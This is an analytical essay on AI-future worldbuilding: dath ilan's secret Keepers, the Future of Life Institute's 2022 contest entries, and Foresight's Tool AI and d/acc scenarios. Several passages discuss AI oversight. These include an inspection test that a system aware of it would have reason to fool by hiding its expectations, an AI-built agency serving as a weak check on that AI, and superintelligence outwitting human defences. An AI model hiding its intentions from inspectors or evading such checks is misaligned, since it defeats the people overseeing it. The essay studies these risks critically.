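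Readers disagreed about whether this was believable. Some pointed out that natural disasters account for very little of the remaining 3%. One cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put the existential risk from supervolcanoes at about one in a thousand per millennium and the risk from asteroids far lower. A sceptic replied that a long future contains many kinds of threat, and a thousand of them at 0.003% each would add up to the whole 3%. He suggested political upheaval, such as the rise of a faction that wanted to introduce permanent death as a punishment. Both calculations are fine, and studying dath ilan more closely can't settle the disagreement, because the only threats it contains are the ones Yudkowsky thought of.

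The price is weaker evidence about alignment than about survival, because a cautious civilisation might revive its dead by slower means without ever building a superintelligence. If dath ilan had only a 50% chance of solving alignment, with revival certain if it succeeded and 94% likely if it did not, the market price would still be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94, or 97%. However, Yudkowsky confirmed in a private message to a reader that he thinks dath ilan would actually solve alignment in 97% of worlds.

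A real market would also struggle to produce this number. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that revival is certain otherwise. Anyone who bet against revival would win only if everyone died, when nobody would be left to pay them. Traders therefore have no reason to make that bet, and the price rises towards 100% even though they think the chance is 90%. Most traders have also never heard of the main danger. One reader said that if the Keepers had enough money to outbid everyone else, the market would become "a press statement from the keepers". Yudkowsky's defenders answered that ordinary traders know the Keepers have better information and leave the price alone. That may be true, but then the price reflects the Keepers' opinion rather than the combined knowledge of a billion people.

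The Keepers' opinion is Yudkowsky's own. No real traders risked money on the figure, and he could have written 60% without changing anything else in the scene. The figure is evidence that he thinks human beings could solve alignment with enough ability, time and discipline, even though he expects Earth to fail. But it doesn't show which of dath ilan's advantages he thinks matter most. Its researchers are cleverer than ours, its institutions cooperate better, and it started work generations before it had the computers to build anything dangerous. The reader who compiled the relevant passages strongly suspected that coordination mattered most, but the figure would be the same if ability did.

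### Who checks the Keepers?

In *Project Lawful*, a student in Cheliax asks Keltham how likely his government was to be secretly corrupt. He settles on "maybe 2%", mostly because a dark conspiracy wouldn't teach people to think for themselves and have them rehearse defeating its army. His listeners find this outrageously low. Keltham may be right about the corruption, but he grew up without discovering his civilisation's enormous secret project.

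Keltham is more uneasy about the Keepers, and remarks that if they were corrupt, "they could in fact be steering Civilization that way". The central objection to dath ilan is that he would have no way to find out. Voters can't punish a policy they have never heard of. The accounts Keltham was proud of demanding can't have shown the project's real purpose. His teacher used the argument about Elzbeth to persuade him that people need a reason to go along with a system, but that argument assumes they know what they are going along with.

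The markets don't help much either. Markets on a policy's effects usually cancel all bets if nobody adopts the policy. So when the Keepers defeat a proposal, they get their money back and nobody learns whether they were right. They could be wrong about computer science for a century without losing a bet. Governance could test the predictions by adopting some unpopular proposals at random, but the Keepers would surely think this far too dangerous with computing.

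Brennan's *dark ilan* turns this into a funny piece of fan fiction. Its hero, Vellam, a former cheese inspector of average intelligence, worked out the secret about AGI and kept it to himself for two years. He reported himself when he decided that he preferred isolation in the hidden laboratory to inspecting cheese. There, a Keeper gives him the official explanation for hiding history, which is that it would reveal how fast computers improve. Vellam answers that this would justify hiding a century or two, not whether people invented fire before farming. He has also noticed that every ship avoids a certain triangle in the Pacific, and that society spends a suspicious amount on the welfare of cats.

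The Keepers in the story have sworn never to lie, but they may mislead people with true statements. Vellam concludes that he is right because the Keeper questions his evidence and assumptions but never says he is wrong. In fact, the universe is already full of unaligned superintelligences, some of which humans used to make deals with, and the Keepers hid history to conceal them. The AGI secret is real, but it is also fairly safe, and the Keepers use it to test the character of people who discover it.

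The Keepers in Brennan's story have good intentions, which makes it more useful than a story about tyrants. A population that has learned to accept "the true answer is an information hazard" can't tell whether a secret is necessary, or whether there is more than one. The system also recruits its most capable critics, who are best placed to object, while everyone outside goes on believing that things are under control. About one in ten of the laboratory's residents discovered the AGI secret for themselves and now live and work there, and Vellam's reward for uncovering the second secret is to become a Keeper.

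Honest Keepers could still make mistakes that secrecy makes harder to catch. Publishing the general theory helps, but outsiders who don't know what the theory is for can't tell whether the project has misapplied it or is working on the wrong problem. If everyone who understands the danger has had the same training and lives in the same place, they may well share blind spots.

The best defence of the design starts from how dangerous the knowledge is. Suppose a hundred groups could build a superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance of doing so carelessly. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Compared with that, a 2% chance of corrupt guardians looks worth accepting. The number of groups matters more than their average wisdom, so even a very sensible public might prefer not to know. The Keepers also went to the elected government rather than seizing power.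 The highest Keeper objected to giving the Representatives her full reasoning "now", before there were safeguards to stop it spreading, which at least leaves room for a proper explanation later.

Yudkowsky also gives dath ilan more protection against its guardians than most utopias have. Counting the rehearsal festivals, Civilization spends more on making sure it can defeat a corrupt military than on the military itself. The armed forces are designed to resist corrupt Keepers, and an order of Meta-Keepers exists only to watch the Keepers. Governance also tries to make it hard for soldiers and Keepers to trust each other enough to plot together.

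These measures would help against a coup. They would do much less about a Keeper who sincerely misjudges a risk, or who keeps a secret for fifty years longer than necessary, because the public can't use its training in revolt until it knows something is wrong. The comparison with 63% also overstates the benefit of secrecy. The halts and the surveillance would reduce the number of groups able to build the machine even if everyone knew their purpose, so secrecy could only help with the risk that remained. That risk might still be considerable, since a public explanation would tell ambitious people what to look for. But this kind of secrecy has to begin before the idea is widely known, which is no longer possible on Earth, and AI 2040 relies on more open research.

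Some other parts of the design are also stipulated. When readers asked Yudkowsky how dath ilan had solved various problems, several felt that his answer amounted to saying that its people were better at coordinating. One objected that cleverness alone wouldn't be enough. If a drug regulator and a drug company both employ cleverer people, the regulator finds more errors but the company hides them better, and patients may be no better off. Dath ilani are supposed to foresee such traps and agree to avoid them, and the case for trusting the Keepers rests on the same assumption. Keltham doesn't claim that this settles the matter. He tells his students that Civilization has complicated safeguards against its own guardians because it couldn't find simple ones, and that "nobody is happy about that".

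## The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a contest in which entrants had to describe a world that already had AGI. Dath ilan would have broken the rules, because it has spent generations avoiding AGI. Unlike Banks and Yudkowsky, who could set their own terms, FLI's entrants all worked from the same date, technology and happy outcome, and had to explain how humanity had got there. Readers can therefore compare many answers to one question.

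### Rules, entries and prizes

The announcement, Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, set out seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
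- There are still problems, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world is not a dystopia, and the future looks bright.

Each world also had to be plausible, though not necessarily likely, and "aspirational", meaning somewhere people would want to live. Two of the organisers explained their choices in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Yelizarova said 2045 was close enough for most people now alive to imagine being there. Aguirre said they kept geopolitics much as it is so that AI would be the one big change. He admitted to "a little bit of tension" between a machine that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar, and left the entrants to resolve it.

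An entry had four parts. The first was a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, and judges marked down entrants who covered fewer than 23 years. Entrants also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following someone through a day in 2045, and made a work that wasn't text, such as a picture, a video or a piece of music. Finally, they answered fourteen questions, nearly all in under 250 words each. Some asked how the imagined world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided arms races, and whether it had one dominant system or many. Others asked for the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and which human rights Americans enjoyed less than they did in 2022.

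The parts of each entry had to be consistent with each other, so a treaty in the timeline ought to affect somebody's day. This requirement is probably the best feature of the method. Anyone can write that self-driving cars exist without giving it any thought, but as Aguirre pointed out, a writer who puts a character in one after a night's drinking has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on its passenger.

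Teams had from 1 January to 15 April to prepare their entries. Judges chose the finalists, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their worlds. The public then had a month to vote and comment before the judges ranked the finalists. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* reports 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 finalists.

A press report from 2022, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, agrees about the teams and finalists but gives the purse as $140,000, while FLI advertised up to $100,000. The prize schedule may explain the difference. FLI offered $20,000 to the winner, $10,000 to each of two runners-up, $2,000 for each of five third places and $1,000 for each of ten fourth places. That adds up to $60,000, and the judges could award another $10,000 as they wished, so the total would be $70,000 if every winner worked alone. But FLI didn't want people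 to lose money by sharing, so it paid bigger teams more. A team of five got double, which would bring the total to $140,000 if every prize went to a team that size. The advertised $100,000 lies between these totals and is about what an organiser would budget for a mixture.

### To Light

Mako Yass of Auckland won first prize with *To Light*, which he wrote alone. The Future of Life Institute interviewed him for *Imagine A World* (2023), its podcast about the eight worlds that won first, second or third prizes. He said he entered mainly because other people kept saying the rules were impossible to satisfy. He thought they had a good point, "but there were holes in it", and he went looking for them.

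By 2045 in Yass's world, an AI has designed Brightmoss, a pill that cures most diseases and greatly lengthens life. Drones shaped like doves deliver it free. Some people have moved their minds into a sturdier form and live in huge structures around the sun. All of this depended on a system of inspection.

Yass thinks that if developers keep training more powerful systems, one system will rather abruptly start making its own decisions and acting on them. People usually get new things wrong the first time, and here they would have no second attempt. In *To Light*, researchers learn how to find out what an AI system intends and expects, and they test each system before its release. The podcast's host gives the example of a team reporting that a new system expects humans to be extinct within fifty years of its release. Yass hopes the fright would lead to a worldwide alliance, whose best researchers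 would work together in secure virtual spaces until they had built a safe AGI.

The test doesn't have to be very reliable to cause the fright. Suppose inspectors detect a dangerous system only three times in ten, and they examine ten such systems. If the results are independent, the chance that they detect at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But the alliance also has to decide at the end that its own machine is safe to release, and this test would pass seven dangerous machines out of ten. The test would probably become less reliable as the systems improved, because a system that understood the inspection would have a reason to hide what it expected. Yass's plan therefore also needs a more reliable test, which is much harder to build.

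The politics could also go wrong. Every government warned in a report that a machine could end humanity would also learn how powerful the machine is. Some might join the alliance, while others might conclude that a rival was close to a decisive weapon and hurry to catch up. Yass needs most of them to join.

His other institution addresses inequality by giving every person an equal share of all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach, along with the best possible financial advice. He hopes this would keep wealth nearly even without further redistribution, although he calls the question unclear and says he doesn't know exactly how the shares would work. But even with good advice, some people would be luckier than others, and some might sell their shares. The lesson about Elzbeth in dath ilan's schools applies here too. If the shares go only to people alive at the time of the division,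 those born later have little reason to respect it, and in a world where hardly anyone dies they can't expect to inherit much.

One of Yass's stories is about people who refuse the pill and live in simpler communities. Nobody forces them to take it, but he regards each of their deaths as a tragedy, and most of what happens in his world after AGI arrives is an effort to persuade them. He told the podcast that very few people probably live this way, and that he never made this clear. They are a more interesting subject for a day-in-the-life story than contented people with no problems.

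### Core Central

Yass's alliance does not believe the machines until it has tested them, whereas the countries in *Core Central* let a machine run much of the world. Seven researchers from two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, won a second prize for *Core Central*. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises the world they created, which they named Meraki.

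The team set out to solve coordination between countries, which struggle to act together on health, inequality or dangerous technology because each has its own administration and interests. In Meraki, a few frightening incidents with runaway AI lead governments to spend far more on alignment, require AI systems to be aligned and explainable, and sanction countries that refuse. The first AGI then develops a system of "Cores", which nearly all countries adopt. Core Central runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, under an unclaimed part of Antarctica. It directs continental and regional Cores, which handle administration closer to where people live. Because communication and processing have physical limits, the regional Cores make many decisions by themselves.

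Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. People deal instead with Avatars, cheerful and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats, and that constantly exchange information and instructions with the Cores. A United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, employs officers to make sure Core Central takes account of values from many cultures.

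The agency looks like a weak check. Core Central, an AI system, created it, and some of its officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. If Core Central's values were slightly wrong, it might have built the same error into the agency, and the Avatars would not notice. The human officers could still object, but they would depend on the Cores for most of what they knew. Even the Culture has more protection, because it has many Minds and the good ones can act together against a bad one. Meraki's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the alignment research that came before the Cores, and CSER's summary acknowledges that the extra funding for this research mattered more than the agency.

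The world also fits the rules awkwardly. FLI asked for a balance between the US, the EU and China, but its description in *Imagine A World* has Core Central eventually taking the world "beyond" nation states. Perhaps the balance still holds in 2045 because governments have little left to fight over.

### Peace Through Prophecy

The other second prize went to *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley (Future of Life Institute, *Imagine A World*, 2023). It has the most detailed institutional design of the four. *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner, 2022) starts from the response to COVID-19. Wagner doubts that governments that handled a familiar and widely predicted danger so badly could handle AI, so he would improve them first.

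The improvement begins almost by accident in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork. A few provinces go further and let economic models adjust some tax rates, or use AI research tools and prediction markets to judge policies. These provinces do well, and their neighbours copy them. Each reform makes the next one easier, because a government with a good way of comparing policies can also use it to compare ways of governing.

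The American version is a form of futarchy, in which voters or their representatives set goals and prediction markets are used to choose the policies for reaching them. Congress argues over an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP instead of passing laws directly. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index. A law that is forecast to raise it passes automatically if it is easy to understand, respects people's rights and meets a few other basic requirements.

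Suppose the index gives 40% of its weight to life expectancy, 30% to trust and 30% to GDP. Traders expect a law to raise the GDP score by two points and lower the trust score by one. The index changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 1, or +0.3, so the law passes. If Congress had given trust 50% and GDP 20%, the change would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.1, and the law would fail. Lobbyists would therefore target the weights instead of the laws, and most voters would find that harder to follow. The index wouldn't count anything that Congress left out, so laws that damaged it would still pass. Dath ilan's schools warn pupils about this mistake, which they call Goodhart's Curse. A commenter on Wagner's post cited a 2021 essay by Vaintrob, who concluded that the effective altruism community shouldn't spend resources on promoting futarchy.

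Meanwhile, the great powers are building AI into their armed forces. In 2038, systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture, and each side's response provokes the other's. For about a day, until their leaders talk, the US and China both wrongly believe they are being invaded. People call this the Flash Crash War, after the 2010 stock market crash that trading programs caused in a similar way. The scare leads to the Delhi Accords in 2040. Governments nationalise the top laboratories and merge them into a single Alignment Project. They take over chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research, and secure nuclear command systems and the equipment for making viruses. They also limit inequality and the speed of economic growth, so that nobody gains too much of an advantage. The public can still use AI of roughly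 human ability through a controlled service. The most advanced designs stay in secure laboratories, where several teams try different approaches and attack each other's work.

In Wagner's mechanism, provinces and countries copy reforms that make them richer, but nothing rewards them for noticing a danger that hasn't happened yet. The process might even reward whoever deploys AI fastest. His own timeline seems to support this, since after fourteen years of better government the great powers are still rushing to deploy AI and paying too little attention to alignment. They change course only because of the near-war. Wagner could fairly answer that the reforms matter afterwards, when the markets and AI-assisted analysts quickly identify what needs fixing and governments act on it. But then the plan also requires a crisis that nobody can arrange, one that frightens everyone, kills hardly anyone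 and comes a few years before the first really superhuman designs.

In a closing note of caution, he describes his task as telling the most realistic story he could under unrealistic constraints, and says that even the people in his world might well fail to solve alignment. He asks readers not to use any of the entries as proof that things will be fine. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he was speaking "from a position of doubt", because nobody has properly tried ideas such as his "affinity cities", in which people with a shared interest choose a small town together and move there. He likes a world with many different arrangements because people could see which ones worked.

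### Computing Counsel

*Computing Counsel*, by a team of three, won one of the five third prizes. In its world, AI systems advise people, who still make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) introduces team member Mark L as a machine learning expert and amateur writer. The episode opens with the question of whether technology has to leave people lonely or could make them feel more connected.

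Advice is the least drastic of the four answers. Like Wagner's markets, it addresses the problem that people often choose badly, but it doesn't require a treaty, a new constitution or a computer in Antarctica. A person describes a decision to the adviser, hears the likely consequences and remains responsible for the choice. Each official can adopt it separately and ignore it when it's wrong.

They might not go on ignoring it, however. Suppose an official faces a series of yes-or-no decisions. She gets 80% of them right on her own, and her adviser gets 95% right, with independent errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The adviser is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. So when they disagree, the adviser is right about five times out of six. A sensible official would soon start deferring to the adviser, which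 would then in effect be governing. If the adviser had a hidden fault that mattered only in rare and important cases, she would be out of practice at spotting it.

Much also depends on whom the adviser works for. FLI had met this problem in 2019 at the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a similar exercise with 40 or 50 people. Participants imagined AI assistants with a duty of loyalty to the user, like a lawyer's duty to a client, so that an assistant couldn't secretly serve the company that made it. Such a duty would deal with a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't help an official whose honest adviser was mistaken.

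### Fixing the happy ending in advance

All four worlds are at peace in 2045 because the contest rules required it, so the contest cannot show which institution works best. If all 144 teams had relied on prediction markets, all 144 worlds would still have avoided war. The judges could only assess how convincingly each team explained the required outcome.

The rules excluded much that a government would want to consider, including a war over AGI, a country seizing control, recovery from a disaster, and a treaty postponing AGI past 2040. The timelines also stopped in 2045. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that a team could satisfy the rules with a world that steadily improved while an unaligned AI prepared to kill everyone by 2050. He expected the judges to mark this down, but a team that had overlooked such a danger would produce the same timeline unintentionally.

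On 21 January 2022, FLI added to the announcement its reason for requiring worlds without wars, upsets in the balance of power or catastrophes. It said the arrival of AGI will bring these difficulties, so ruling them out makes entrants work out how people avoided them. Yelizarova thought this was harder than imagining what could go wrong, because a detailed good future needs an answer to each of the big problems. Aguirre compared society to a person with no goals, who ends up wherever circumstances push them. He agreed that parents should imagine their child getting run over, but said that parents who imagined nothing else would never think about the child's opportunities.

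Critics in the comments doubted that an honestly imagined world could meet the conditions. Several expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and to change everything, including who holds power. An organiser replied that forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years, and that he wanted to vary one thing at a time. Another commenter calculated that a gradual takeoff could leave at least six years between AGI and anything like a singularity. On one common definition of a gradual takeoff, the world economy completes an eight-year doubling, which is about 9% growth a year, before its first two-year doubling. If AGI arrives halfway through the eight-year doubling, four years of it remain, followed by the two-year doubling. The most hostile critic answered that even this would upset geopolitics,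 and he may well be right, since China grew at about 9% a year for three decades and greatly changed the balance of power.

One of the winners more or less agreed with the critics. Michael Vassar, a former head of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, won a third prize with two colleagues for *Hall of Mirrors*. Its one AGI, Siren, is quarantined at Google DeepMind, which screens anyone who wants to hear the music it composes. Outside, weaker AI has split humanity into media bubbles whose members can't agree on what is real. In the episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* about his world, Vassar said that AGI would probably come more slowly than in his story and that people would survive for that reason. He found it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance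 of surviving. He also put the chance that his imagined system would collapse well before 2045 at over 70%, perhaps over 80%.

FLI's rules therefore required him to write about the path he thought most dangerous. AGI had to arrive early and humanity had to survive, a combination he considered nearly impossible. A world in which AGI arrived in 2070 would have been more believable and might have taught readers something about how to slow the technology down, but the judges would have had to reject it.

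Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made the most useful criticism in the comments. He didn't mind good endings, but he worried that entrants would reach them by adjusting facts that nobody controls, such as how hard alignment is or whether a small accident gives warning of a large one. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID-19. They would write about a milder virus and better masks, and a government that planned from their stories would choose lockdowns that did harm but weren't strict enough to work.

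Suppose each infected person passes the virus to 1.8 others in the story, but to 3 in reality. A lockdown that halves infections lowers the first figure to 0.9, and the outbreak dies away. It lowers the second only to 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing, and the public has endured a lockdown that didn't stop it. The story's policy advice was wrong because the story was wrong about the virus, which no policy could alter.

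Kokotajlo suggested that entrants start from realistic background conditions and then describe actions that lead somewhere good. The actions could be extremely difficult, because people can still attempt them. An organiser agreed that a world is interesting when things go well because of people's choices rather than luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. Kokotajlo thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the results.

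Judged this way, the four winners are mixed. *Peace Through Prophecy* gives people plenty to do, but it needs the right sort of crisis, and Wagner conceded that he had played "on easy mode" by making the reforms look effortless. *To Light* relies on inspectors being able to read AI minds, which may depend on the machines rather than on anything people can choose. *Core Central* needs the first AGI to have good intentions. The advisers in *Computing Counsel* need the least from politics, but they still have to be trustworthy. All four worlds therefore assume a solution to at least part of the alignment problem.

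Wagner noticed the same thing among the other finalists, whose stories he found surprisingly gloomy. They worried about giant corporations and the climate, but many entrants didn't seem to realise that alignment was difficult, and he thought they were too optimistic by default. This is perhaps the best evidence for Kokotajlo's objection, because these entrants assumed the most important problem was easy without realising it, rather than to cheat. FLI asked directly how AGI had stayed safe in one of its fourteen questions, but it seems that entrants could still be vague in 250 words.

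Other critics went further and called any appealing vision that couldn't come true a lie. That seems too harsh, since FLI said it wasn't asking for predictions. One defender thought it fair to write about a good outcome with a 30% chance, but agreed that a story with a 0.001% chance could mislead. He added that every ambitious company begins as an unlikely and over-specific story, such as a plan to build a private rocket that ends with the firm funding a trip to Mars. The comparison helps, but a rocket company finds out fairly soon whether its rocket flies, while someone who reads about dove-shaped drones gets no such correction and may never see the contest's list of rules.

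### What the contest led to

FLI wanted the contest to help people think more positively about the future, and hoped it would also bring policy ideas, new collaborators and better ways of talking about risk. It sought better ways of talking about risk because it worried that if its own warnings were too vivid, people might react to a possible disaster regardless of how improbable it was, and turn against the technology altogether.

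The contest did attract people. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommended a four-page comic about a country that chooses its government by lot and uses AI to talk to animals, and a Kenyan team's world in which "digital nations" replace today's states. The ideas behind the winning worlds were perhaps less varied than 44 countries would suggest. *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels by a historian, came up in the podcast episodes on both *To Light* and *Peace Through Prophecy*, and it contains a close counterpart to Yass's doves. Foresight Institute later ran its own 2045 worldbuilding challenge. The winner in its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, *Cities of Orare*, is about AI-powered prediction markets. People who already follow the subject seem most likely to win these contests, and they have read many of the same things.

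Wanting to win may also have made the worlds tamer. Vassar said one teammate had mostly helped him judge what he could get away with. This teammate thought one scenario was too political, so they left it out. In it, the Democratic establishment lets blatant fraud in an American election install the comedian Jon Stewart as president. Vassar still considered it the sort of thing that could really happen. A commenter on the contest announcement had worried that if the most likely route to a good future was one FLI wouldn't want to publish, entrants would have little reason to describe it.

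Yass thought the exercise had been "really useful", mainly because a vivid world lets people believe that they can build something large and new. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, hosts an outside reader's short, unsigned notes on three of the winning worlds. The reader summarised the inspections in *To Light* and the accords in *Peace Through Prophecy*, but gave up on working out what a Core was and found the whole thing "less helpful than I thought it would be". These are one person's notes, but the reader was apparently looking for policy ideas, which FLI had hoped the worlds would supply.

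There seems to be no proper study of whether the contest changed anyone's mind or any policy. FLI has more evidence that the 2019 summit had an effect. Aguirre said that the idea of loyal AI assistants had led to two published papers and some new initiatives, and that he probably wouldn't have thought along those lines without the exercise. The summit had fewer people and no prizes, and Aguirre, who was in a position to pursue the idea, took part himself. The 2022 contestants mostly had to hope that somebody at FLI would take up their ideas. One reader of the contest announcement asked the organisers to report that summer on how it had gone.

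## AI Pathways: two alternatives to racing for general AI

FLI's contestants had to imagine worlds in which AGI exists by 2040. In August 2025, Foresight Institute published AI Pathways, two scenarios about getting many of the benefits people expect from AGI without racing to build it.

In the Tool AI world, developers concentrate on powerful systems that help people and do little on their own. In the d/acc world (short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), people speed up technology but favour the kinds that protect against harm and keep control in many hands. Foresight Institute chose these two because people often mention them but rarely work them out in practical detail.

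Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports, drawing on interviews with experts and several rounds of comments on drafts. Thirteen people contributed to each. The economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped with Tool AI, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, helped with d/acc. The contributors do not necessarily endorse the result. Each report presents a scenario that runs to 2035, with a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible and its internal tensions.

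The project is part exploration and part recommendation. On the *AI Pathways* home page, the Foresight Institute suggests that policymakers consider how their proposals would need to change in each world, much as British officials do with their five scenarios. But it also asks readers which future they would most like to help bring about, and offers only these two, both attractive.

### Tool AI

Foresight describes Tool AI as "advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope", which speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Anthony Aguirre, who helped run FLI's contest and contributed to this scenario, treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination, which Tool AI lacks, is what makes AGI dangerous. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be brilliant at that one task, while a chatbot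 can discuss almost anything but responds only when a person prompts it.

People therefore make the decisions in this world, and AI gives them better information and faster research. Tools can still take over much of somebody's job, so people need an income that doesn't depend on wages. AI Pathways proposes capital dividend funds, which are national or regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens. Poverty is still a problem in the scenario. A commenter on the launch post was more hopeful and expected automating office work to raise demand for physical jobs, at least until robots could do those too.

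The hardest thing to explain is why nobody builds general agents anyway. A developer can turn a capable chatbot into an agent with a fairly short program (a wrapper) that carries out the chatbot's suggestions, reports the results back and prompts it for the next step. The chatbot supplies the generality and intelligence, and the wrapper adds autonomy. A country that allowed powerful chatbots but banned agents would have to police a great many small programs.

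Companies also have a commercial reason to add the wrapper. Suppose a company's AI proposes 1,000 actions a day, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time staff can do. A rival that lets its system act unsupervised saves those salaries, so the careful company will be tempted to have its staff approve proposals without reading them, and its AI would then be a tool in name only.

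Aguirre's proposals would change these incentives. In *Keep The Future Human* he argues for caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence, and expects tools to remain an enormous industry under them. But a fixed cap would gradually stop working. If programmers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the cap would allow systems that originally needed 32 times as much computing as it permits. The cap would have to keep falling in every country with enough chips to matter, which requires a treaty of the kind AI 2040 describes.

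He also discusses mathematically proving that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. People can do this today for quite short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will extend it to wrappers and eventually to AI systems themselves. Such proofs would be valuable to a company that wanted to keep its agents under control, but they wouldn't restrain a company that didn't use them.

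Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The same commenter was surprised, because banning AI agents had received one of 39 votes in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum and little support in another on LessWrong. The two findings are compatible, since someone can prefer a world without powerful agents and still think a ban would fail. The survey also implied a permanent ban, while the experts' preference may have been only for the near term. Neither group was a random sample.

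Foresight replied that most of the experts saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that preserves "option value". People could still build AGI later, once they had adapted to the tools and prepared institutions to handle it. This is a good answer to anyone who fears losing the benefits of AGI forever, since people can reverse a decision to wait but perhaps not a decision to build AGI. It is a weaker answer to a company worried about its rivals, because humanity keeps the option while everyone waits, but a company that waits alone may find that someone else builds AGI first.

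### The d/acc world

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin revisits the idea of d/acc a year after proposing it. He is enthusiastic about technology but has a few specific fears, mostly about superintelligent AI, which might destroy humanity or permanently take away its power if people build it badly. He would still speed technology up, but favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that make it easier to do harm.

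In Foresight's version, local groups make decisions from the bottom up, coordinating with one another and using systems designed to protect privacy. Much of what they build is ordinary, such as small power networks for towns, with solar panels and batteries, that can disconnect from the main grid during a blackout. Container farms and seed cooperatives provide a minimum of food if the big suppliers fail. Scientists divide their careers among universities, open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, so no single institution can end a scientist's career. If AI makes it easier to attack a power station or release a pathogen, a society with its own backup power and food would suffer less harm.

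AI Pathways suggests ways for these systems to earn money. A town's batteries can store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when prices rise, or help keep the grid stable for a fee. The most successful projects in the scenario stay connected to the grid and sell such services, an approach the commenter agreed with.

He doubted some of the costs. Batteries are currently far too expensive for days of storage, he wrote, and farming under artificial light is inefficient. The business model makes the battery problem worse. A battery that a town fills and empties daily can earn money every day, but extra capacity kept full for the third day of a blackout may earn nothing for years, so only towns with money to spare will buy it. The scenario includes this result as "resilience inequality", with well-off communities able to keep going for days while poorer regions remain fragile. The commenter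 suggested pumped hydropower or compressed air as cheaper storage, but these are cheap mainly on a large scale, so they are less suited to a world of self-reliant towns. He was keener on letting parked electric vehicles supply the grid.

None of this stops a rival from building general agents. Defence is supposed to make such agents less harmful once they exist, and for many dangers that could be enough. A town with its own power can keep running through an attack on the national grid, whoever launched it. But backup batteries are little use against a superintelligence that can outwit everyone who maintains the batteries. Decentralisation also increases the number of groups that might build a superintelligence carelessly, which is why dath ilan went to such trouble over secrecy.

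A related worry is that careful groups will lose out even if nobody attacks them. The LessWrong essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* raises the possibility that goodness is "inherently anti-competitive", so that coalitions which invest in safety and human agency fall behind those that don't. How much this matters by 2035 depends on how much growth a country gives up by being careful. If a careful country grows at 4% a year and a reckless one of the same size at 5%, the reckless one is only about 10% richer after a decade. If general agents raise the reckless country's growth to 15% while the careful one grows at 5%, the reckless one ends up about two and a half times as rich, and could probably afford to overwhelm its neighbour's defences.

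Someone replying in the same discussion argues that coordination needn't be so hard, and points to AI 2027, in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a third system to enforce a treaty between them. That example doesn't help the d/acc world much, because it assumes that somebody has already built and aligned superintelligence.

The project's closest thing to an answer is that the two worlds can be combined, a possibility Erkers discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Each covers some of the other's weaknesses. Limits on agents would leave attackers with weaker weapons, and spreading the tools widely would make it harder for one company or government to use them against everybody else. But someone has to enforce the limits, and an authority able to inspect every large computer is the sort of central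 power that d/acc is meant to avoid. Anyone proposing the combination therefore needs to explain who that authority would answer to.

### What the forecasting questions add

Foresight presents the scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements", so no event can prove them wrong. It partly made up for this by working with Metaculus on forecasting questions about important milestones in each world. Writing such a question forces an author to specify what would count as success and by when, and outsiders can then estimate how likely that is.

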